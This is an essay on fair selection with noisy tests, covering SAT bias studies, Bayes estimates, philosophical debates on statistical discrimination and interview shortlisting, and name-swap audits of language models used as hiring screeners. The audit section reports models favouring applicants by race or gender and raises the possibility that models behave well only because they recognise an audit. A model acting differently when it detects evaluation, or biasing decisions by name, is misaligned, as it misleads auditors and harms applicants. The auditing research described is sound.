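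The SAT has since moved from paper to computers. According to the summaries on the College Board's *SAT Validity* page, the digital test predicts college performance as well as the paper one, and the results held for the groups of students examined. The errors in the table can still occur when the correlation is strong within each group, because a test can rank students equally well in two groups while a single prediction line for both groups overestimates the grades of one.

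Sanchez (2025), a researcher at ACT, used a different standard in *Predicting College Freshman GPA*. He predicted whether each of 4,711 students at ten public colleges in one southern state would average at least a C in the first year. He then compared the groups' error rates as ratios and accepted ratios between 0.8 and 1.25. An ordinary regression on ACT scores tended to do better by this standard than a more complex machine-learning model designed with fairness in mind, and leaving out race did not introduce notable bias. He recommends that colleges use test scores and school grades together, since a model that relies on only one can be less fair to African American and low-income students.

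The accepted range for these ratios is wide. A model that correctly predicted success for 90% of the successful students in one group and 72% in another would pass. Sanchez also checked his models on only 1,413 students, about 185 of them African American if the split was proportional. Borsboom and colleagues proved that even an unbiased test gives different error rates for groups with different averages, so a ratio inside or outside the range wouldn't show whether the ACT is biased.

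### Measuring bias and prediction together

Few studies have examined measurement and prediction in the same data. Culpepper, Millsap and colleagues analyzed both in College Board data on students who enrolled at 176 colleges between 2006 and 2008. The SAT then tested critical reading, mathematics and writing. They assumed that one common ability affects all three scores and that the reading score is unbiased. They then asked whether students with the same common ability but from different groups got the same mathematics scores.

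Matching students by their noisy reading scores would produce a gap in mathematics even if no part of the test was biased, so the researchers used two-stage least squares. In the first stage, they predicted reading scores from writing scores and other information, such as group membership. Luck on the writing test is independent of luck on the reading test, so the predicted scores contain none of the luck in reading. In the second stage, they related mathematics scores to these predictions and to group membership.

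On average, Black students scored 0.35 standard deviations lower in mathematics than White students with the same common ability, and Hispanic students scored 0.19 lower. The writing test showed almost no difference for either group. The mathematics difference was significant at the 1% level in about 74% of the 247 comparisons between Black and White students and 30% of the 264 comparisons between Hispanic and White students.

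A third of a standard deviation is a large bias, but the estimate depends on two assumptions. The first is that the reading test is unbiased, because the method measures bias in mathematics only relative to reading. If the reading test also underestimated Black students' ability, the bias in mathematics would be larger than 0.35 standard deviations, and if it overestimated their ability, the bias would be smaller. The second is that the college cares about the ability common to all three parts, two of which are verbal. If some students were taught mathematics less well than English, their mathematics scores would be lower than their common ability suggests. The method would count this as bias, although a college choosing engineers might regard it as a real difference in preparation.

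In the same study, noise in the test scores also explained only a little of the gap in first-year grades. Black students averaged 0.19 grade points lower than White students with the same test scores and school grades, and 0.17 lower after the correction for noise. For Hispanic students, the difference fell from 0.10 to 0.09. About a quarter of the differences that were statistically significant at the 5% level were no longer significant after the correction, partly because the corrected estimates are less precise.

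The two main findings are hard to reconcile if grades measure only ability. If the mathematics test lowers Black students' scores, they should earn better grades than White students with the same scores, but they earned worse ones. Culpepper and his co-authors suggest that bias in the mathematics test may partly explain the gaps in prediction, because those gaps were more common at colleges where they detected the bias (66% of comparisons, against 34% elsewhere). In the college's model, however, such a bias would shrink the gap. The association could also arise because both the bias and the gaps are easier to detect at colleges with more students in the data.

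### Swapping the name on an application

Researchers can avoid most of these problems when the scores are automated. They give a language model the same application twice, changing only the name, and compare the ratings. Ability is the same in both versions, so the average difference in ratings measures Δb. The researchers don't need to know the group averages, the reliability or how the applicant would have performed.

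These audits matter legally. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose software screens applicants for many large employers, must face claims that it discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), published that month, audited 14 models. Each model acted as a hiring manager and answered yes or no to 24,024 pairs of applications for about 6,000 real American jobs. The applications in each pair differed only in the name, which was distinctively Black on one and distinctively White on the other.

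The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, output "yes" more often for candidates with White names, by 2.1 percentage points. A large field experiment with human recruiters had found a gap of 1.6 points within employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.9 points, while most later models favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for either race or gender.

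An average gap can understate how many decisions a name changes. Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the largest gap in favour of Black names, gave different answers to the two applications in 15% of pairs. Most of these differences cancelled out, leaving a net gap of 3 percentage points. For applicants, a name that changes decisions unpredictably adds noise as well as bias.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on job applications, loan applications and emergency patients. The models rated each case from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four cases. Across 40,726 requests, none of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. The models rated cases with Black names 0.047 points (0.04 standard deviations) higher than cases with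 White names.

A model might behave well only because it recognises the audit. When four candidates had identical applications and different names, the models always ranked them as equal. When the researchers asked openly what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The models also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't show how they treat race in particular. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore made the audit less obvious by mixing names with applications of different quality. Only 2% of answers then mentioned a bias test. They still detected no penalty in hiring, and the data were precise enough to exclude one larger than about a twentieth of a position in the ranking. The limits for lending and medical triage were much looser.

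The order in which candidates were listed mattered at least as much as their names. The first candidate listed gained 0.11 positions on average. This effect is noise if the order is random, but bias if applicants from school A always come first.

Other audits have had different results. For *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five older models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1.0% to 2.8%. Besides names, the versions differed in pronouns and in stereotyped descriptions, such as "technical" for men and "understanding" for women. When the descriptions were the same, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

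Keita and colleagues also summarise earlier studies with conflicting results. In one 2025 study, a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave higher scores to women but lower ones to Black men. In another from the same year, Karvonen and Marks gave models realistic details about the employer, and interview rates shifted towards Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points, even though the prompts included instructions to avoid bias. These studies used different models, tasks, prompts and demographic markers, so a gap found in one audit is weak evidence of how another system will treat the same applicants.

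Most audits compare one name with another, which reveals the difference in bias between groups but not whether having a name raises or lowers both groups' scores. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) added résumés with no name. Including either a male or a female name lowered one model's rating of an underqualified candidate and raised another model's rating of a well-qualified candidate. If every applicant has a name, a shift that is the same for everyone doesn't affect how they compare.

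It is also unclear what the rating represents. If the college treats it as a raw score, the gap is a bias that the college can subtract. But a language model may already be making something like a best estimate of ability, and it could be using the name as a clue about the group's average, as Phelps's employer used skin colour. Swapping names detects the gap but doesn't show whether it comes from a bias in the score or from the use of group averages.

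### What stays hidden when only the name changes

A machine marks the SAT's multiple-choice questions without considering names, so swapping the names on two answer sheets would reveal no bias, even if Culpepper and his co-authors are right that the mathematics test is biased. The bias they report is in the questions and answers, which a name swap leaves unchanged. Similarly, an audit that swaps names on résumés can't detect that a model undervalues a college most of whose students are Black, or marks down a dialect, unless the researchers vary those features too. It also can't show whether ratings are less accurate for one group, because it doesn't compare them with candidates' actual performance.

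The economists Aislinn Bohren, Peter Hull and Alex Imas separate these cases in a framework that *Treatment effects without multicollinearity?* (2024) explains. Total discrimination is the difference in treatment between equally qualified people from two groups, and it is the sum of direct and systemic discrimination. Direct discrimination is the difference in treatment between equally qualified people from the two groups who also share other characteristics, such as education and work history. Systemic discrimination is the difference that arises because equally qualified people from the two groups differ in the characteristics the decision-maker sees.

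In the college's model, the score is the characteristic the college sees, and ability is the qualification. Direct discrimination is the gap between applicants with the same score and ability. Total discrimination is the gap between equally able applicants over many exam days, and systemic discrimination is always rΔb. The table uses averages of 52 and 48 and a reliability of 0.5, and shows the gaps in favour of A.

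| College and exam | Direct | Systemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the school, unbiased exam | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Uses the school and corrects a 4-point bias for A | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Uses the school but misses a 4-point bias for A | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Ignores the school, 4-point bias for A | 0 | 2 | 2 |

An auditor who changed only the school's name on each application would find a gap of 2 points in the first and third cases and none in the other two, but equally able applicants from B are at a disadvantage in all four.

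The survey *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* connects this framework to a 2020 argument by the sociologists Mario Small and Devah Pager that economists overlook discrimination that comes from an organisation's rules rather than from anybody's prejudice or guesses about groups. A college can discriminate in this way by applying the same cut-off on a biased exam to everyone, even if its staff never see which school an applicant attended.

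For real decisions, the split between direct discrimination and differences in background depends on which characteristics the researcher can observe. *Treatment effects without multicollinearity?* estimates that Black workers earned $3,740 a year less, of which $2,230 was direct discrimination and $1,510 came through differences in background, such as education and previous employment. If employers could see something relevant that the data didn't record, its effect would be counted as direct discrimination.

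## Is the best use of the score an unfair use?

Suppose that a college has made no mistakes. It knows its exam's bias and subtracts it, it knows the average ability at each school, and it gives every applicant the most accurate estimate that her score and school allow. In the example with averages of 52 and 48, an applicant with an ability of 70 still has a 58% chance of getting in from school A and a 42% chance from school B. Someone who thinks this wrongs the applicant from B might argue as follows:

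1. Fair selection gives equally able candidates the same chance of acceptance, whatever their group.
2. If scores are noisy, selecting by the Bayes estimate gives equally able candidates from different groups different chances, except in special cases, such as groups with the same average ability, the same spread of ability and the same noise.
3. So, outside those special cases, the best use of a score is not a fair use of it.

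The conclusion depends on a mathematical claim about Bayes estimates and a moral claim about fair selection. In the normal model, the mathematical claim follows from the formula for the cut-offs, but no algebra or data can prove the moral one. "Best" in the conclusion means only the smallest average squared error. Anyone who applies the argument to a real exam also needs evidence that the groups differ in average ability or in noise.

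Equally able applicants can have equal chances even if luck affects who is selected. The complaint is that an applicant from B needs more luck than an equally able applicant from A.

The maxim that like cases deserve like treatment doesn't establish the moral premise because, as Deborah Hellman points out in *Algorithmic Fairness* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2025), it can support either side. It can mean that people who are alike in what the selector cares about should get the same score, or that people with the same score should be alike in what the selector cares about.

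### Can a college owe anything to an ability it can't see?

Colleges see only evidence of an applicant's ability. On one view, they therefore owe equal treatment only to applicants with equal evidence, much as a jury that weighs the evidence properly has done its duty even if it convicts an innocent defendant. Bovens (2016), in *Selection under Uncertainty*, takes this view when he defends employers who pass over some candidates for interviews. He argues that even if the best candidate deserves the job, it would be unfair to appoint someone while knowing that another candidate is better, and an employer who is unsure who is better hasn't done that.

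But the college is ignorant only about individuals. It can calculate before anyone applies that, among applicants with an ability of 70, its rule will accept 58% of those from A and 42% of those from B. Similarly, a city that builds its only fire station in the north doesn't know whose house will burn, but it knows that help will take longer to reach a fire in the south, and people there can reasonably complain before a fire happens.

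The principle that equal evidence should be treated equally doesn't clearly support the Bayes estimate either. On an unbiased exam, the Bayes estimate for a score of 70 is 61 if the applicant is from school A and 59 if she is from school B. If the evidence is the score alone, the college is treating equal evidence unequally. The college can answer that the evidence differs because the applicants' forms name different schools. This is statistically correct, but it assumes that the college may count an applicant's school as evidence about her.

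The applicant from B also has little control over what the evidence shows. The philosopher David Gray Grant, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes, calls a similar problem "evidentiary unfairness". For example, a poor person who would certainly repay a loan often has no way to show a bank that she differs from her neighbours.

### May the school count as evidence?

In 1976, the psychologists John Hunter and Frank Schmidt argued that disputes about fair testing often come from three incompatible ethical positions:

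- Unqualified individualists want the selector to choose the people with the highest predicted performance and to use any information that improves the prediction, including race or sex. They think that ignoring a valid predictor is unfair to the people it favours.
- Qualified individualists also want the best-predicted people, but they forbid the selector to use certain facts, such as race or sex, even where these would improve the prediction.
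- Supporters of quotas want each group to receive a fair share of the places. An ACT research report notes that people fix these shares in advance, "on the basis of value judgments about fairness".

With an unbiased exam and a bar of 60 in the college's example, the three positions lead to different cut-offs. An unqualified individualist sets them at 68 for school A and 72 for school B. A qualified individualist who forbids considering an applicant's school uses one cut-off for everybody. A supporter of quotas who wants the same acceptance rate at both schools must set B's cut-off 4 points below A's, because B's average score is 4 points lower.

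Only the single cut-off gives equally able applicants equal chances. The quota gives an applicant from B a better chance than an equally able applicant from A, and the Bayes estimate gives her a worse one. But the single cut-off gives equal chances only because this exam is unbiased and equally noisy for both schools. If the exam favoured A by 4 points, a qualified individualist, who ignores the school, couldn't subtract them from the scores of A's applicants.

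People who would forbid the use of group membership often say that everyone has a right to be judged as an individual. A well-known case from 1995 shows the appeal of this idea. The African American historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at a Washington club, the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom, when a woman handed him her coat check and asked him to fetch her coat. Even if most of the Black men in the club that evening were staff, many philosophers think she wronged him by relying on that fact.

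Taken literally, a right to be judged as an individual would forbid almost any use of a test. When the college turns a score of 75 into an estimate of 72, it relies on what other applicants from the same school are like, and it would do so even if all its applicants came from one school. Mulligan (2017), in *Uncertainty in Hiring Does Not Justify Affirmative Action*, describes a factory that tests applicants by having them make widgets. Some applicants will do better in the test than on the assembly line, so even this test is only a proxy for the work. Mulligan concludes that "everything is a proxy" and that some statistical discrimination is unavoidable.

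Philosophers have therefore proposed narrower versions of the right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some would forbid judgments based on membership in certain groups, and some would require selectors to consider more detailed information as well. Benjamin Eidelson would allow generalisations even about race and sex if the selector also considers how a person's own choices set her apart from the group. Frederick Schauer argues, almost in the opposite direction, that equality sometimes requires ignoring real differences between individuals.

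Renée Jorgensen, who writes about predictions in law enforcement, argues that citizens must be able to anticipate which facts the authorities will use as predictors and to avoid those facts by their own choices. She also objects to using characteristics people didn't choose as evidence that they have broken the law. If we extend this to admissions, the exam score meets her conditions fairly well, since applicants know about the exam and can prepare for it. The school average meets them poorly, because a teenager rarely chooses her school and can do almost nothing about the abilities of other applicants from it.

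### People and coins

The college's estimates are accurate in a sense that many people find fair, and perhaps fairness requires only this kind of accuracy. Among applicants with an estimate of 60, those from A and B both have an average ability of 60. If the college prefers an applicant with an estimate of 61 to one with 59, it can truthfully say that it expects the first applicant to be more able.

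*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) offers the best-known argument in this direction. Hedden imagines that each person receives a random coin, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. A predictor uses the chance on each label as its predicted chance of heads, and predicts heads if that chance is above one half.

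| Room | Chance of heads on the label | People | Coins that land heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 12 | 9 |
| A | 0.125 | 8 | 1 |
| B | 0.6 | 10 | 6 |
| B | 0.4 | 10 | 4 |

No other method predicts better, and this one doesn't use the room to make its predictions. In each room, 10 of the 20 coins land heads. Among people whose coins land heads, the average prediction is 0.69 in room A and 0.52 in room B. The prediction is wrongly tails for one in ten of these people in room A and four in ten in room B. This is because room B has more coins whose chance of heads is near one half, and those are harder to predict.

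Hedden considers eleven statistical criteria of fairness that other writers have proposed, and his predictor violates ten of them. It satisfies only calibration within groups, which requires, for example, that 60% of the people with a prediction of 60% get heads in each room. Since the predictor is obviously fair, he concludes that the other ten criteria can't be necessary for fairness. He also argues that calibration matters because, without it, the same prediction would be different evidence about people in different groups.

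This is a strong argument against comparing people by outcomes that depend on later luck, but it doesn't challenge the moral premise about equal ability, because Hedden's predictor treats equally able people equally. In the example, the number on the label corresponds to ability. The predictor reads that number perfectly, so two people with identical coins always get the same prediction, whichever room they are in.

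The case is more like the college's if the labels are hidden. Suppose that in room A, 90 of the 100 people have a coin with a 0.3 chance of heads and 10 have a coin with a 0.1 chance, while in room B, 10 have a 0.3 coin and 90 have a 0.1 coin. A predictor who knows only which room each person is in should predict 0.28 for everyone in A and 0.12 for everyone in B. Both predictions are calibrated. But someone in B with a 0.3 coin gets a prediction of 0.12, while someone in A with the same kind of coin gets 0.28, so it is no longer obvious that nobody has a complaint.

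Hedden considers a similar case in a footnote, where everyone in one room has a 0.1 coin and everyone in the other has a 0.3 coin. Calibration then requires the predictor to use the room. He suspects that if fairness can't require both calibration and ignoring the group, we should drop the requirement to ignore the group. But in his version, people in different rooms never have the same coin, so the question of whether equally able people from different groups are treated equally doesn't arise.

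In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises another reply, which she wrote with three colleagues. They distinguish predictions based only on facts about the person, such as the label on her own coin, from predictions that draw on data about other people. Most real predictions, including the college's estimates, draw on data about other people, and Hertweck and her colleagues think that these may have to meet fairness requirements that the coin predictor doesn't have to meet.

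Calibrated estimates can also lead to unfair decisions. If the exam were pure noise, the best estimate would be 52 for every applicant from A and 48 for every applicant from B. These estimates would be perfectly calibrated, but with a bar of 50, the college would accept everyone from A and reject everyone from B, including B's most brilliant applicant. Hedden himself thinks that calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness, so he does not go as far as saying that fairness requires only equal expected ability.

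Fairness may not even require calibration. Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that in ordinary hiring we don't think a lack of calibration makes a procedure unfairly biased. An orchestra that auditions players behind a screen gives equally good performances equal marks. If the players come from groups that differ in average ability, players from different groups with equal marks will not have exactly equal expected ability, but few people would call the screen unfair for that reason.

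The college also has to choose which groups to calibrate for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Lily Hu points out that only a perfectly accurate predictor can be calibrated for every group that people belong to. Applicants whose ability the college estimates at 60 have the same expected ability at both schools, but their expected ability may differ between two towns.

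The same entry describes a related proposal by the philosopher Benjamin Eva, who would require the average prediction for each group to match the group's actual average. The fully informed college meets this requirement with average estimates of 52 and 48, but a college that ignores schools doesn't, because its average estimates are 51 and 49. Eva thinks it unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is riskier. The entry's counterexample is airport security, where everyone's bag is scanned although some passengers pose more risk than others, and which most people regard as a model of fairness.

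### Accurate for whom?

A college makes larger errors on average if it ignores applicants' schools. In the example with an unbiased exam, ignoring the school raises the average squared error from 50 to 51, and the increase is the same for applicants from both schools. It seems odd to demand that the college ignore schools out of fairness to B's applicants when doing so makes its judgments of them less accurate.

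But the average hides a difference between more and less able applicants. The table shows the average squared error at several levels of ability.

| Ability | From A, college uses the school | From either, college ignores the school | From B, college uses the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 61 | 50 | 41 |
| 50 | 26 | 25 | 26 |
| 60 | 41 | 50 | 61 |
| 70 | 106 | 125 | 146 |

At B, taking an applicant's school into account makes the estimates more accurate for applicants with an ability below 49 and less accurate for those above it. At A, it makes them more accurate for applicants above 51. The college therefore judges B's weaker applicants, whom it would reject anyway, more accurately, and the ones it would want less accurately. The estimates for B are more accurate as a whole, but this doesn't help an applicant from B with an ability of 60.

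The Stanford blog post gives other answers to the accuracy objection. Differences between groups often come from past discrimination, such as rules that kept women out of universities, and they can change. A selector who relies on these differences may help preserve them. If few women get in, other women may doubt themselves and do worse in the next exam, which then seems to confirm the original difference. Finally, a group may not weigh the two kinds of error as the selector does. It may lose more when the selector rejects its qualified members than when unqualified ones are hired, for example because the rejections leave young people with fewer role models.

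Information about groups can also make selection fairer, since the college needs it to correct a bias. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that many designers wrongly assume American law forbids every use of racial classifications, which stops them from making their programs as fair and accurate as possible. Someone who accepts the moral premise can therefore let the college consider an applicant's school to correct a bias, and object only when the college moves its estimates of applicants towards their school's average.

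An appeal to accuracy also justifies giving a proxy only as much weight as its accuracy supports. Mulligan's example of too much weight is academic hiring, where the prestige of a candidate's doctoral university largely determines who gets a permanent post. Research he cites finds that earlier publications and the speed of finishing the doctorate predict later productivity better, and that prestige adds little once these are known. He thinks justice requires selectors at least to use the most accurate proxies available and to weight them by their accuracy. A committee that lets prestige outweigh publications therefore can't defend its decision as an optimal inference.

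### Whose fault is the gap?

Aigner and Cain traced the difference in averages to discrimination that workers faced before they looked for a job. One can accept that equally able people get unequal chances, and that something has gone wrong, but blame bad schools or whoever wrote a noisy exam rather than the selector.

Hedden defends a general version of this view, that a fair prediction can lead to unfair results because of background conditions in society or the way people act on the prediction. He draws an analogy with a city that wants to reduce both traffic and inequality. A charge for driving at rush hour burdens poor drivers most, but the city can keep the charge, without complicated exemptions, and cut taxes for people with low incomes. Mulligan likewise thinks that racial justice requires investment in the education and health of Black children, and that hiring preferences come too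 late.

But the college usually can't cut taxes or fund schools. Hedden acknowledges that the people who design or use a prediction often have no power over the policies that would put things right, and in at least some such cases he sees good reason to modify or abandon a prediction that is fair in itself. Calling the prediction fair and the world unfair therefore doesn't excuse the college from responding.

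Hellman goes further and argues that selectors themselves have a reason not to compound an injustice. If B's applicants have had worse teaching because of past discrimination, a college that rates them lower because of the school's average carries the injustice into a new part of their lives. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she adds that other reasons can outweigh this one.

*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) proposes a test that separates the exam score from the school average. Evidence passes if it would still be informative in a similar world without the injustice. The paper contrasts a predictive policing program, which fails, with a camera-based system, which passes. Suppose that unfair school funding causes the whole difference between the averages of A and B. With fair funding, the averages would be equal and an applicant's school would not be informative about her ability,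 but her exam score still would be. The test therefore counts against the school average and in favour of the score. The paper is mainly about punishment, though, and rejection by a college is a milder burden.

None of this applies if the averages differ for an innocent reason. For example, school A might let only its best pupils apply. The college would then have no earlier wrong to compound or to blame, but an applicant from B with an ability of 70 would still have a 42% chance instead of 58%. The moral premise implies she has the same complaint as before. Readers who think she has no complaint in this case should probably reject the premise and base their objection on past injustice instead.

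Unequal noise raises the question of fault differently, because it can give equally able groups unequal chances. Dorst and Salow discuss a case in which an admissions committee knows one set of universities better than the other. One of their two diagnoses is that the injustice may be purely structural, with no committee member to blame, as in a tragedy of the commons. They worry that this diagnosis encourages people to treat the problem as society's and do nothing.

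Alternatively, the committee may have failed in a duty about how it gathers and manages evidence, called a zetetic duty after the Greek word for inquiry. It drew the right conclusions from what it knew, but it should have made sure it knew as much about the less familiar applicants as about the others. It could have done this by learning more about the less familiar applicants or by ignoring some of what it knew about the others.

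On this diagnosis, a person can be at fault for making an inference even if the inference itself is sound. The diagnosis also needs a limit on how much a committee must find out, since there is always more to learn about someone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Seth Lazar and Jake Stone propose a limit for predictive models. They consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its designers could improve it for that group without unreasonably harming predictions for everyone else.

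Dorst and Salow also warn against inferring prejudice from unequal results. Selectors who know they have reasoned carefully will dismiss an accusation of prejudice as ignorant or malicious, and may then overlook the unfairness that remains.

### Whom should an employer interview?

Interviews can gather better evidence, but Bovens argues that the usual way of choosing interviewees is a mistake. The UK's Equality Act 2010 allows an employer to favour someone from an underrepresented group over another candidate only if the other candidate is no better qualified, and government guidance also applies this to shortlists. In Bovens's example, an employer can interview three of six candidates for one job. Three are certain to be an 8 on a ten-point scale. The other three each have a 20% chance of being a 7, a 70% chance of being an 8 and a 10% chance of being a 9, so each has an expected score of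 7.9.

If the interviews remove all doubt, an employer that interviews the three certain candidates will hire an 8. If it interviews the uncertain ones instead, there is a 27% chance that at least one is a 9, and its hire has an expected score of 8.26. The better shortlist is therefore the one whose candidates have lower expected scores.

The right choice depends on who else is on the list, so giving each uncertain candidate a fixed bonus would not solve the employer's problem. Bovens adds a candidate with a 90% chance of being a 10 (a genius) and a 10% chance of being a 0 (a fraud). An employer with two interviews should see her and a candidate who is certain to be an 8. With three interviews, it should see her and two of the uncertain candidates, and leave out the certain 8.

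Bovens thinks selectors are often less certain about underrepresented candidates, because these candidates' schools and careers are less familiar and because test anxiety or prejudice distorts some of their results but not others. He says he found no studies that measure this extra uncertainty. If he is right, a purely self-interested employer will interview more of these candidates than the Act's rule allows.

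Mulligan replies that uncertainty hurts the people whom Bovens hopes to help. He uses the same model as Phelps and the college, in which noise lowers the estimates of applicants with high scores. He also objects that a sensible employer in Bovens's example would keep the three certain candidates in reserve and hire one of them if all the interviews went badly. But keeping them in reserve raises the expected score slightly, to 8.27, so this objection supports interviewing the uncertain candidates.

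The two models describe different effects of the same noise, and the college's example can contain both, although Mulligan calls them incompatible. Suppose again that ability averages 50 at both schools and that the noise has a standard deviation of 5 for A and 10 for B. The college has one place left. It could give it to someone whose ability it knows to be 60, or first interview one more applicant, which would reveal her ability exactly.

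| Applicant | Estimate before the interview | Expected gain from interviewing her |
|---|---|---|
| From A, estimate of 60 | 60 | 1.8 |
| From B, estimate of 59 | 59 | 2.3 |
| From A, score of 70 | 66 | 6.2 |
| From B, score of 70 | 60 | 2.8 |

Bovens is right about applicants with similar estimates. The one from B is the better choice for an interview even if her estimate is a point lower, because she is more likely to turn out to be excellent. But Mulligan is right about applicants with the same high score, because noise lowers the estimate for the applicant from B by 6 points, and the chance that she is better than estimated doesn't make up for that. Rules for shortlisting can therefore repair only part of the disadvantage. *"Soft" Affirmative Action and Minority Recruitment* also reports that policies that add minority candidates to the pool can lead employers to hire fewer of them if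 evaluations of those candidates are noisier, even when the candidates are just as good.

Bovens and Mulligan also disagree about fairness. Bovens holds that the three certain candidates can't complain, since the employer didn't know that they were better and was trying to find the best person. Mulligan answers that there is a 0.8% chance that all three uncertain candidates turn out to be 7s, and that Bovens's employer would then hire a 7 while knowing that it had turned away three 8s. The employer can avoid this problem by keeping the three 8s in reserve.

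Mulligan's other criticism is harder to answer. An employer who prefers some candidates because their group is harder to assess is using group membership to make hiring more efficient, and people defend racial profiling on the same grounds. Mulligan asks why we should be uneasy about using facts about a group's average but not facts about its variance. A consistent qualified individualist would reject using either.

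### Ability that injustice has shaped

Some critics think it is not enough to give equally able candidates equal chances. If B's pupils had bad teachers, a pupil from B who reaches an ability of 60 may have achieved more than one from A who reaches 70. Treating equally able pupils equally then extends the injustice B's pupils suffered at school into the next stage of their lives.

Hicks (2026), in *The SAT as a proxy debate over reparations*, makes this case about American colleges. He regards success at college as a product of policy, because the United States ties school funding to housing costs and leaves poor children malnourished. He thinks the SAT could be a racially neutral basis for admission only after society had redistributed resources to equalise opportunity. He adds that some people who want the University of California to use the test again also oppose the remedial courses that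 would help underprepared students catch up.

Someone who makes this objection rejects the premise that equally able candidates should have equal chances, but still agrees that using the Bayes estimate is unfair. If fairness requires the college to favour applicants who have had fewer opportunities, a rule that gives them worse chances than equally able applicants from A is even less fair.

Much depends on what the college means by ability. So far, ability has meant what applicants can do now, which averages 48 at B. Suppose the college instead cares about how well applicants would do after equally good teaching, and that this potential averages 50 at both schools. Suppose also that differences in teaching add 2 points to everyone's score at A and take 2 from everyone's at B. The scores are the same as before, but the 4-point gap between the schools' average scores is now a bias instead of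 a difference in ability.

A fully informed college subtracts the bias and moves both applicants towards a mean of 50. A score of 70 becomes an estimate of 59 for the applicant from A and 61 for the one from B, the reverse of the estimates for present ability. Because the schools' averages are now equal, applicants with equal potential have equal chances. Exam results can't settle whether the college should select for potential or present ability.

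There are good reasons to care about present ability, since students must be able to follow a course when it starts and surgeons must already be able to operate. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, separates the fairness of a procedure from questions of distributive justice, and argues that procedural fairness rests on a single formal criterion. On such a view, Hicks may be right that society owes something to B's pupils, but that doesn't make the admissions procedure unfair. The separation is easier to accept for surgeons than for first-year students, since much of a college's purpose is to develop abilities that its applicants don't yet have.

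### When one kind of fairness excludes another

A last objection comes from the incompatibility theorems. If no imperfect test can meet every attractive standard of fairness when groups differ, then any procedure will be unfair by some standard, and it seems arbitrary to condemn the Bayes estimate for failing one.

But when the demands conflict, the college can still choose to meet the one for equal chances. If its exam is equally noisy for both schools, it can subtract any known bias and then use one cut-off for everybody, though it gives up calibration between the schools and a little accuracy. If the noise is unequal, equal chances are much harder to achieve, because the college would have to measure B's applicants more precisely or A's less precisely.

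People draw different lessons from the theorems. Hedden infers that most of the conflicting criteria are not requirements of fairness. Hicks accepts the criteria and concludes that a fair SAT is impossible in an unfair society. That conclusion assumes that fairness requires both calibration and balance, so someone who thinks one of them is enough has no reason to accept it. Ben Green and Lily Hu, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, warn that treating a conflict between statistics as proof that fairness is impossible is "mistaking the map for the territory".

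A selector may also think that several of the demands matter. Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, uses a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi to argue that such a selector should rate each procedure by a weighted sum. The selector assigns a value to each level of accuracy and to each level of fairness on every measure that matters, then adds these values, giving more weight to the measures that matter more. A small loss of accuracy can then be worth accepting for a large reduction in the gap between equally able applicants. Kinney's argument does not determine the weights, which are left to moral argument, and an unqualified individualist would give the gap no weight.

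## What can a selector change, and at what cost?

A college that wants to treat equally able applicants alike can correct its exam for bias, ignore applicants' schools, test applicants more often or give up the exam. To compare these options, we keep average ability at 52 for school A and 48 for school B, and the standard deviation at 10 for both ability and noise. We also assume that the schools send equal numbers of applicants and that the college has places for 8.7% of them, the share it accepted when it required a best estimate of at least 60.

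| What the college does | Accepted from A | Accepted from B | Chance at ability 70, from A | Chance at ability 70, from B | Average ability of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the best estimate | 12.9% | 4.5% | 58% | 42% | 63.4 |
| Corrects the bias, one cut-off | 10.9% | 6.5% | 52% | 52% | 63.3 |
| Ignores the school, exam favours A by 4 points | 12.9% | 4.5% | 58% | 42% | 63.4 |
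| Ignores the school, exam favours A by 8 points | 14.5% | 2.8% | 62% | 31% | 63.3 |
| Ignores the school, exam favours B by 4 points | 8.7% | 8.7% | 45% | 61% | 62.9 |
| Gives two exams, uses the best estimate | 12.4% | 5.0% | 71% | 60% | 65.3 |
| Gives two exams, corrects the bias, one cut-off | 11.2% | 6.2% | 67% | 67% | 65.3 |

For scale, a lottery would give the accepted students an average ability of 50, and a perfect exam would give them 68.6.

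### One cut-off on corrected scores

If the college subtracts its exam's known bias and accepts everyone with a corrected score of at least 69.4, equally able applicants have equal chances of admission, though applicants with the same raw score may get different decisions.

Using the single cut-off instead of the best estimate lowers the average ability of the accepted students by only about 0.12 points. Suppose each school sends 1,000 applicants. The college admits 129 from A and 45 from B if it uses the best estimate, and 109 and 65 if it uses the single cut-off, so 20 people from A lose their places to 20 from B. Those who lose their places have corrected scores between 68 and 69.4 and an average ability of about 60.3. Those who replace them have corrected scores between 69.4 and 72 and an average ability of about 59.3. The overall average falls by much less than this one-point difference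 because the other 154 students are admitted under either rule.

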